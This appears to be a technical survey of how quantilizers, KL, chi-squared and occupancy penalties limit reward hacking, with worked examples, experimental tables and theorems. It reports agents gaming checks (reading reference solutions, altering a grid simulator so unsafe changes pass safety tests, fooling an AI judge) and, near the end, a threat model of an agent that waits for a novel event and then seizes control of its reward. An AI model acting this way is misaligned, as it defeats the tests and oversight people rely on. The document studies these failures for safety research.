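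Suppose there are 100 distinct bad responses, which together make up 0.1% of the output. By the theorem, people could label 70,000 ordinary responses and, with 95% probability, still end up with a model that gives bad responses more than a tenth of the time. If they instead sample from a distribution that covers the responses training might come to favour, about 1,500 labels are enough. The theorem pessimistically assumes that a label corrects the judge only on the exact response labelled. But in experiments on clinical notes and flattery, correcting the judge on ordinary samples left the reward hacking in place, while correcting it on samples from the new distribution reduced the hacking.

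### Quantilizing a plan

The 1/q guarantee covers a single choice. Suppose a harmful scheme takes ten steps, and at each step the baseline makes the required move 10% of the time. The baseline completes the scheme once in ten billion attempts. If the required moves score highest and the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, it completes the scheme every time. Over T steps, the bound on expected harm grows to (1/q)^T times the baseline's, or ten billion times here. To keep the overall factor at ten, the agent would need q ≈ 0.79 at each of ten steps, or 0.977 at each of a hundred, and would do little more than copy the baseline.

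A KL penalty on the whole plan instead adds up over the steps. The scheme incurs a penalty of 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23 nats, so at β = 1 the agent would carry it out more than half the time once its reward exceeded that of the alternatives by more than 23 points. This penalty deters the agent if rewards are small.

Quantilizing whole policies keeps the factor at 1/q, however many steps they contain. The agent ranks policies by their total expected reward and draws one from the best fraction q. This is difficult because there are so many policies. Three actions and ten steps give 59,049 fixed sequences, and there are many more policies, because a policy specifies an action for every situation that might arise. An agent could sample plans from the baseline and test them in a simulator, but with q at one in a million it would need to simulate about a million plans to find one in the best fraction. In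 a small environment with known rules, a designer could instead use linear programming to cap the agent's occupancy measure at 1/q times the baseline's for every state-action pair. This gives the same bound for costs that add up over time, but real environments have far too many states for this method.

An agent that accepts any good-enough plan might also build a maximiser to do its work, because a maximiser is an effective way to get good-enough results. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if the baseline rarely delegates to maximisers. How rarely it does so depends on the job, since engineers often write optimisation programs. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

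Choosing actions that are less than optimal does not remove the tendency to seek power either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the earlier theorems about optimal policies to many other decision rules. If most high-scoring actions keep the agent's options open, an action picked at random from the top tenth will probably do so too. Any protection therefore has to come from a baseline policy that seldom seeks power.

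### Quantilizing when the reward signal is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. A maximizer stays in the shower, while the paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

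Let k of the n states be corrupt, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. In the worst case every corrupt state makes the list and is really worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least (1 − δ)n states make the list. A random pick is then corrupt with probability at most k/((1 − δ)n), and otherwise earns at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

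δ · (1 − k/((1 − δ)n))

which is largest when δ = 1 − √(k/n). If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.938 per step, compared with almost nothing for a maximiser that settles in a corrupt state.

The proof also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, which real environments seldom allow. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version without this assumption, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

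They also explain why the agent should sample states rather than actions or policies. If a hundred high-scoring actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, an agent that picks among them at random nearly always ends up in the shower. The same happens with policies when many of them get their reward from the same corrupt state. Quantilizing policies still keeps costs to at most 1/q times the baseline's, but a baseline that picks uniformly among policies may already spend much of its time in the shower.

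Everitt and colleagues ran this agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile and up to four good ones, each worth 0.9. After a million steps with four good tiles, an ordinary learning agent averaged 0.009 true reward, while the quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent averaged 0.38 at δ = 0.2 but 0.05 at δ = 0.8, the value the formula recommends. Most tiles in this grid were worth only 0.1, which violated the assumption that good states are plentiful. The results also varied widely between runs, as expected for an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

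Ryan Carey tested quantilization on harder tasks in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). Carey modified three standard environments, including a hopping robot and a pinball game, so that the proxy reward differed from the true reward. Quantilizing from demonstrations did better than the alternatives in all three. But Carey found that this advantage depends on the proxy overestimating performance. If the proxy underestimates it, either pure imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee.

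Aspiration-based agents are a related idea. In a version proposed by Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver in 2024, designers specify a range for the expected result, and the agent plans to land within it instead of scoring as high as it can. Different plans can meet the same target. The robot can average 1.9 points by taking the short way 90% of the time and the long way otherwise, or by taking the long way 90% of the time and holding up the photograph otherwise. The designers hope to use this freedom to apply further safety criteria, such as closeness to a baseline.

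### Overoptimisation in language models

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a language model moves away from its starting point in pursuit of a learned reward. People's judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its ratings and optimised language models against the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed two curves:

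Best of n: d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxy models generally allowed more optimisation before the decline.

"Best of n" means generating n responses from the model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. It is closely related to quantilizing with q = 1/n, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. It also stays near the starting model, with a KL divergence of only about 3.6 nats for the best of 100 responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that reinforcement learning typically moves the model much further.

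The textbook also says that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance but lengthens training. Gao and colleagues found less benefit. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at the same distance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward can start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so developers need separate evidence about quality to know when to stop training.

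### How developers use KL penalties now

By 2026 KL penalties were still common but no longer universal, and their use depended largely on the kind of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, reports that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, as in mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge.

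*AGPO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason, compared penalty coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using tasks with checkable answers. First-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2% with no penalty and 76.3% with the largest coefficient. Scores on other tests were also one or two points higher without a penalty. These differences mostly disappeared when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. However, without a penalty, performance fell noticeably if training continued for hundreds of steps.

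Leaving out the penalty makes sense if the rule checks for what developers actually want. That is more plausible for numerical answers than for software, since agents in the coding audit described earlier passed tests by reading the reference solution.

Other recipes keep a small penalty. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trains models to resist harmful requests by rewarding confident responses. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the model resisted 98.3% of attacks and had the best general abilities. Doubling the coefficient to 0.01 held the model too close to its starting point and lowered the rate to 93.6%.

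A KL penalty can also preserve the starting model's bad behavior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that if the starting model sometimes produces a bad response, training it never to do so moves it away from the baseline, so the penalty reduces its reward. The reduction is small for rare responses. Removing responses that make up 1% of the output, while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, adds only about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence.

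Some developers periodically replace the baseline with the current model during training. This lets the model keep learning, but it loosens the original constraint. If each round reaches its optimum, five rounds at β = 5 end in the same policy as one round at β = 1, because each round multiplies the odds by exp(r/5). In the three-action example, the share of photographs would rise from 0.6% to 87%. Real training rounds usually stop well short of the optimum, so the effect should be weaker.

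Resets nevertheless improved results when Ackermann and colleagues tested them on a summarising task. They argue that resets lead training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the model barely change its reward. Hacks are often at sharp peaks in the reward instead. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of one formatting detail. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about at least one.

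Their own method, gradient regularisation, aims for flat solutions directly. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters. In their experiments, this did better than a KL penalty. It won more comparisons judged by GPT when the reward came from a learned model, and it stopped models from concentrating on format in mathematics. In one run without it, a small model trained on school mathematics learned to fool its AI judge, and the gradient grew sharply as the true reward collapsed. Regularisation prevented this.

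The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among separate words. The method also does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. A judge that always prefers longer answers might be such a proxy. A KL penalty would at least discourage the model from drifting far toward longer answers, although a weak one would not stop it.

### Whether limited optimisation costs too much

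Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect quantilizers to reduce performance too much. The argument for limiting optimisation is that finding a hack usually takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour designers want. Shah and colleagues object that satisficers and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. They are more hopeful about training with a short horizon and approval. Their view of quantilizers is a forecast rather than a measured result, but the mathematics gives it some support.

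A quantilizer's limit of 1/q applies to brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. If engineers would find a working design once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in ten thousand. To find it reliably, the agent needs q to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows its expected harm to be up to a million times the engineers'. The limit is most restrictive when designers want an agent to do what no person can. It matters much less in jobs that people already do fairly well, where work as good as their best 1% would be very useful.

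Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some limit is necessary in exactly those cases. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed reward for outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its changes still pass the safety tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one change accepted.

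Designers could fix this particular reward once they noticed the problem. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, making the reward safe in general takes an enormous amount of information. The designers do not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so they need to identify a great many safe ones. If any given outcome is attainable with probability at most p, the information required grows in proportion to 1/p. The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which makes the designers' task look harder than it is. A second version assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required would still be impractical.

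Marklund and colleagues call their positive result "Goldilocks' Law". It concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it near a harmless but uninformed policy. However little information the designers can supply, some combination of proxy reward and penalty strength makes the agent do better than that policy, provided only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement, which could be tiny. They accept that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits its value, and regard reducing risk without that loss as an open problem.

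The theorem also doesn't give designers a way to find the right strength. In the three-action example, a safe β depends on how highly the proxy scores the photograph and how often the porters hold it up. Designers who knew both numbers would already know about the hack and could forbid it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a similar point, that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty.

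## Which distance to penalise: rare errors, actions and states

With β = 5, a KL penalty mostly stopped the cup-fetching robot from holding up a photograph worth 10 points, but it failed when a faulty camera gave the photograph 1,000. Designers could raise β to handle that fault. But if the proxy reward can be wrong by any amount, there may be no β high enough, because the KL divergence penalises rare actions with huge rewards too weakly. Some other distances penalise such actions more. Designers can also penalise differences between the states that the agent and the baseline reach, instead of differences between their actions.

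### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors become rare in the baseline's behaviour. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

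A normal distribution is light-tailed, meaning that values ten standard deviations from the average practically never occur. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so one crash can outweigh years of ordinary days.

If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t, lowering all the other probabilities slightly to make room. A share c/t of responses now earns at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

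(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

The first factor shrinks as t grows. The logarithm grows, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. For example, with c = 10:

| Threshold t | KL cost if P(U > t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if P(U > t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

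In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more. With the heavy tail, the agent can get this gain with almost no penalty by making its rare responses more extreme.

If the true reward V is light-tailed, its average stays near the baseline's because the KL divergence is near zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Raising the penalty weight β does not prevent it, because the agent can make the KL divergence as small as it needs to.

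Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are also independent of the true reward. The KL-penalised agent weights each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When the true reward V and the error X are independent, the first factor raises V regardless of how the second changes X. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average of V grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided V has no upper limit.

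Quantilizers have the same weakness. A quantilizer with a very small q picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, a very high proxy reward is most likely due to an extreme error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the chosen responses falls back to the baseline's. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, that average rises without limit.

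These good outcomes depend on the error being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward follows a normal distribution and the proxy measures it exactly, except for responses within one standard deviation of the average, where the proxy adds normally distributed noise with twice that standard deviation. The noise averages zero and has a light tail, but the very highest proxy scores still come from these average responses when the noise is large and positive, so selecting for those scores doesn't increase the true reward.

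### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are not a realistic baseline.

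Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail of rewards, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. If a policy produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama, its KL divergence would be 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. In these tests, an agent could gain far more reward at the same KL divergence by choosing at random from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

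The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so worse errors may exist. A light-tailed reward suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but does not prove it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true reward in practice, which would explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true performance fall as language models optimised a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does.

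The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the cap can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

### Total variation, KL and chi-squared

The total variation distance is a worse choice than the KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that maximises its proxy reward within a fixed limit on this distance. They prove that the agent takes an action more often than the baseline does only if that action is optimal for the proxy. All the probability that the agent shifts away from the baseline's choices therefore goes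 to proxy-optimal actions, even if those are the actions the designers fear and the baseline is perfectly trustworthy.

The cup-fetching robot shows why. The porters take the long way 90% of the time, the short way 9.9% and hold up the photograph 0.1%. Suppose the robot moves ten percentage points from the long way to one of the other actions:

| Ten points move to | Total variation | KL (nats) | χ² |
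|---|---|---|---|
| The short way | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| The photograph | 0.1 | 0.37 | 10 |

Total variation penalises both moves equally, so the robot chooses the photograph, which scores higher. The KL divergence penalises the photograph about eight times as much as the other move, and χ² about ninety times as much. Total variation also allows an agent to do things the baseline never does, whereas any finite KL divergence rules them out.

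The χ² divergence also works against many heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with a tail of 1/t³, the divergence needed for the 10-point gain grows as the response becomes more extreme, from about 10,000 at t = 100 to 100 million at t = 1,000,000. In general, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the baseline. This limit applies only if σ is finite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the average is finite but σ is not. The divergence needed for the same gain then falls to 0.1 at t = 1,000,000, so χ² also fails when tails are this heavy.

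Huang and colleagues give a statistical reason to prefer χ² when the reward is learned from people's comparisons. If the reward model has a typical error of ε on responses from the baseline, its average error on a new policy's responses is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). The χ² divergence thus measures how much less reliable the reward model may become as the policy moves away from the data, which designers need to know when they set a penalty.

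χPO penalises a sum of the χ² and KL divergences. With rewards between 0 and R, it can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy, while the limit with KL alone is exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and nearly 500 million.

In a small example from Huang and colleagues, the baseline policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare responses 0.5% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All other responses are worth 0, so the baseline's average true reward is 0.255. Among 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, a policy trained with a KL penalty and β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its average true reward is only 0.20. With the χPO penalty and the same β, the policy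 gives that response only 3% of the time and averages 0.47. A higher β would help the KL-penalised policy, but Huang and colleagues show that, even with the best β, it approaches the decent response's value exponentially more slowly than the χPO policy as the data grow.

χPO provably competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. The proof applies to training on a fixed set of comparisons. It assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on the difference in reward, and that the model class includes the best policy under the penalty. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as it does in earlier guarantees of this kind.

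Huang and colleagues compared χPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that relies on a KL penalty. They tested both on summarising, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. With one pass through the data and the usual β of 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of its comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, an insignificant difference. With four passes and a β of 0.005, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. So the χ² penalty mainly helped when the settings were badly chosen. Consistent with this, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) shows theoretically that the KL penalty is strictly worse than χ² in the worst case, but that the difference stays limited when the available policies cannot move far from the baseline.

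### A guarantee for correlated proxies

The results so far concern single choices, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for agents that act over many steps. The guarantee depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions in the baseline's occupancy measure. They call a proxy r-correlated if r is above zero. Even then, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the baseline rarely or never visits.

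Write π₀ for the baseline, and σ_R and σ_R̃ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over its states and actions. For any policy π that keeps to states and actions the baseline sometimes visits,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The left-hand side is the improvement in true reward, and the first term inside the large brackets is the improvement in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. The second term is the most that error could have contributed to that improvement in proxy reward. χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

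The proof divides the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. With both rewards in standard units, the remainder has variance 1 − r² under the baseline. Moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward.

Suppose r = 0.8, the agent beats the baseline by 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward, and χ² is 4. Error can account for at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of this gain. That leaves 0.3, so true reward must improve by at least 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² were 9 for the same proxy gain, error could account for up to 1.8, and true reward might have fallen.

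Multiplying out the terms gives an objective the agent can use:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²)

The penalty should grow as the proxy's correlation with the true reward weakens, from zero for a perfect proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, says the penalty keeps the agent close to the baseline when the correlation is weak. A weak correlation also makes the guarantee hard to use. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations, and an improvement in the true reward is guaranteed only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This threshold is 60% for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3.

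### Similar actions, different states

Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to show why the guarantee has to cover states as well as actions. The agent decides how much insulin to give. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the baseline looks similar at each step, but the small shortfalls accumulate and the patient's typical glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

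A small divergence between actions can lead to a large divergence between the states visited. Suppose a robot starts at the top of a ramp that it can roll down but cannot climb, and works for 500 steps. At each step at the top, it rolls down with probability 0.01% under the baseline policy and 1% under the agent's policy. At the bottom, both policies act identically. The KL divergence between their actions averages only about 0.007 nats per step. But the agent spends 80% of its time at the bottom and the baseline 2.5%, so the χ² divergence between the states they visit is about 25.

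Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. A chatbot that writes a single response is an exception. That response determines everything that counts, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The comparison of penalties covered five environments. Two were the insulin and traffic environments described earlier. The others were a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out political costs, a chatbot with a large reward model standing in for the true reward, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength; higher is better.

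| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Baseline policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | – | 6.86 |
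| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | – | 8.54 |

With insulin, penalties on actions prevented the disaster but gave slightly worse results than the baseline. Penalties on occupancy closed most of the gap between the baseline and an agent trained on the true reward. Whether the penalty covered states mattered much more here than whether it used KL or χ². In the tomato grid, both choices mattered. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL was small compared with the variation between runs.

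The χ² penalty on occupancy made the agent safer, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The experimenters also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which designers could not do. However, occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer who had to guess would be less likely to choose a bad one.

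An occupancy penalty is also harder to calculate, because nobody can list how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the baseline's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of how often each occurs under the agent to how often it occurs under the baseline. The agent loses reward where that ratio is high. The theorem assumes the exact divergence, so an agent could escape part of the penalty wherever the second network underestimates the ratio.

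### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem requires the baseline to cover every state and action the agent uses, and even full coverage may not be enough to guarantee an improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the baseline in both rewards while staying in states the baseline visits, but the formula cannot be used to guarantee any improvement. Their objective still prevents reward hacking in such an environment, because the agent can always copy the baseline.

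The guarantee also concerns average reward, which can rise even as a failure becomes more common. Suppose the porters' photograph earns 10 points of proxy reward but is worth nothing, while the proxy reward equals the true reward for the long way (1 point) and the short way (2 points). The correlation between the rewards is then 0.64, and the theorem gives a recommended λ of about 0.31. The best policy under this penalty takes the short way 86% of the time and holds up the photograph 14% of the time. The average true reward rises from 1.10 to 1.73, so the guarantee holds. But the share of requests answered with a photograph instead of a cup rises from one in a thousand to about one in seven.

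If every photograph instead lowers the true reward by 100 points, the correlation falls to −0.61 and the theorem no longer applies. But if the designers estimate the correlation from 500 of the porters' trips, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no photographs. The proxy then matches the true reward perfectly in the sample, so they conclude that r = 1 and set λ to zero, and the robot holds up the photograph every time. As with the automated judge described earlier, ordinary samples may miss the errors that matter most.

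A limit on χ² itself gives some protection against rare events. An event with probability p under the baseline has probability at most p + √(p(1 − p) · χ²) under the new policy. To keep the photograph below 1% of trips, the designers could limit χ² to 0.08. They would only need to know that anything as harmful happens on at most one in a thousand of the porters' trips, so they could set this limit without knowing about the photograph. But such a low limit would also prevent the robot from taking the short way much more often than the porters do.

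### When a KL bound limits the chance of a hack

When an automatic check passes or fails each answer, the reward is always 1 or 0, so it has no heavy tail, but the check can still pass wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a KL penalty guarantees in this case. They use "hack" to mean a wrong answer that passes the check, and they assume that the check never fails a correct answer.

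Let p(0) be the share of answers that pass at the start, when the model is identical to the baseline, and let K be its later KL divergence from the baseline. They model training as an idealised process that never lowers the objective, which is the pass rate minus βK. The pass rate can rise by at most 1 − p(0), so

K ≤ (1 − p(0)) / β

A standard inequality then limits the change in the probability of any event, including a hack, to √(K/2).

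If half of the answers pass at the start, β = 100 limits the change in the hack rate to 5 percentage points, and β = 1 limits it to 50. The largest coefficient in the comparison of mathematics training described earlier was 0.001, which is too small for this calculation to give a useful limit. The inequality also applies to correct answers, so the penalty that holds the hack rate within 5 points prevents accuracy from rising by more than 5 points. Because the inequality limits only the change from the baseline, a 5-point limit is reassuring if the baseline hack rate is 0.1%, but much less so if it is 30%.

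Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the check's results can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The same answers could pass the check in two different worlds, where the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. Training would be identical in both, so any adjustment that reduces hacks in the first world reduces correct answers in the second. The result applies to penalties on KL divergence and on any other distance from a fixed baseline.

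The proof allows any passing answer to be the wrong one. In practice, developers often know something about which answers are likely to be correct, and a penalty may work well on a particular task. Laidlaw and colleagues also assume knowledge of this kind, a correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but developers need some independent judgement of correctness to measure it.

Moya and colleagues tested the value of such judgements on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and failures. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct.

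They then added audits that revealed whether passing answers were correct. Their method makes the hacks that audits find less likely, while changing the growth in the pass rate as little as possible. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when they audited every passing answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited a random quarter of them. The hack in this task was common and always took the same form, so a quarter of the answers contained plenty of examples. Audits would be far less likely to catch a hack that appears once in a million answers.

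## When the trusted policy is only a learned imitation

To penalise a robot for departing from the porters' habits, designers need to know how likely a porter is to take each action. Nobody can write those probabilities down, so designers train a model to imitate people and use it as the baseline. The baseline for a KL penalty on a language model is usually a model trained to predict human text. Cohen and colleagues argue in "RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" that such a penalty may not control a capable planning agent, even if the people who produced the training data would never do what the designers fear.

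### Close to the imitator but far from the person

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can stay close to a model that closely imitates the trusted policy and still be far from the trusted policy itself. Suppose the porters never knock the vase over, but a model trained on their trips gives that action a probability of 1% and otherwise matches them. KL(porters ‖ imitator) is then about 0.01 nats, so the model looks like an excellent imitation. An agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of zero from it, but KL(agent ‖ porters) is infinite because the agent sometimes knocks the vase over and the porters never do.

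The problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator reduces KL(porters ‖ imitator), which rises steeply if the imitator gives almost no probability to something the porters do, but hardly at all if it gives a little probability to something they don't do. The agent's penalty is based on KL(agent ‖ imitator), so the agent can exploit any action to which the imitator wrongly gives some probability. If the imitator gives knocking over the vase a 1% probability, an agent that does so every time has a divergence of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

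More trips through the same room would shrink that 1%, but Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with situations the data do not cover, where a careful imitator should be unsure what people would do.

### Waiting for something new

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run. The imitator assigns a starting weight of 2^(−L) to every program that could describe how people act, where L is the program's length in bits. It then raises the weight of programs that predict people's actions well and lowers the weight of the others. This method is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of preferring simple explanations. K(x) denotes the length of the shortest program that computes x.

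Take any program in this mixture and add an instruction: once event E has happened, search for a plan that scores more than v on the reward U, and follow it. The new program is longer by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

K(U) covers describing the reward, K(E) covers recognising the event, and d is a small constant for the search itself. The remaining term describes a number that determines when the search stops. This number is the target score v multiplied by ξ, the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. Since v can be any score below the best achievable one, it can be chosen to make the product a round number with a short description.

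The new program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When E happens for the first time, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief is on people suddenly starting to pursue U. An agent that does exactly this has a divergence of at most

KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats

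Cohen and colleagues state a bound of Δ / ln 2, but their proof gives a tighter one, Δ ln 2. If Δ is 100 bits, the agent can switch to a nearly optimal plan while deviating from the imitation by about 69 nats. That total covers the rest of the agent's life, however long, except for the few extra bits needed to specify a longer horizon.

The agent can also save its budget until the event E happens, because copying the imitator uses none of it. E only has to be new and easy to describe, such as the first snowfall since the agent was switched on.

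The theorem proves that a high-scoring plan with only a small penalty for deviation exists, but not that the plan is harmful. To conclude that it is harmful, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent can permanently earn nearly the maximum reward only by taking control of how people deliver it, and that the agent is clever enough to see this.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of human demonstrations does not appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that people have not already lived through. This helps little, because by the paper's Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

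The proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is always new when it happens. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a googol, have short descriptions, so a simple event is always still to come. But it may come long after the agent's lifetime, so the proposition is less alarming than it sounds.

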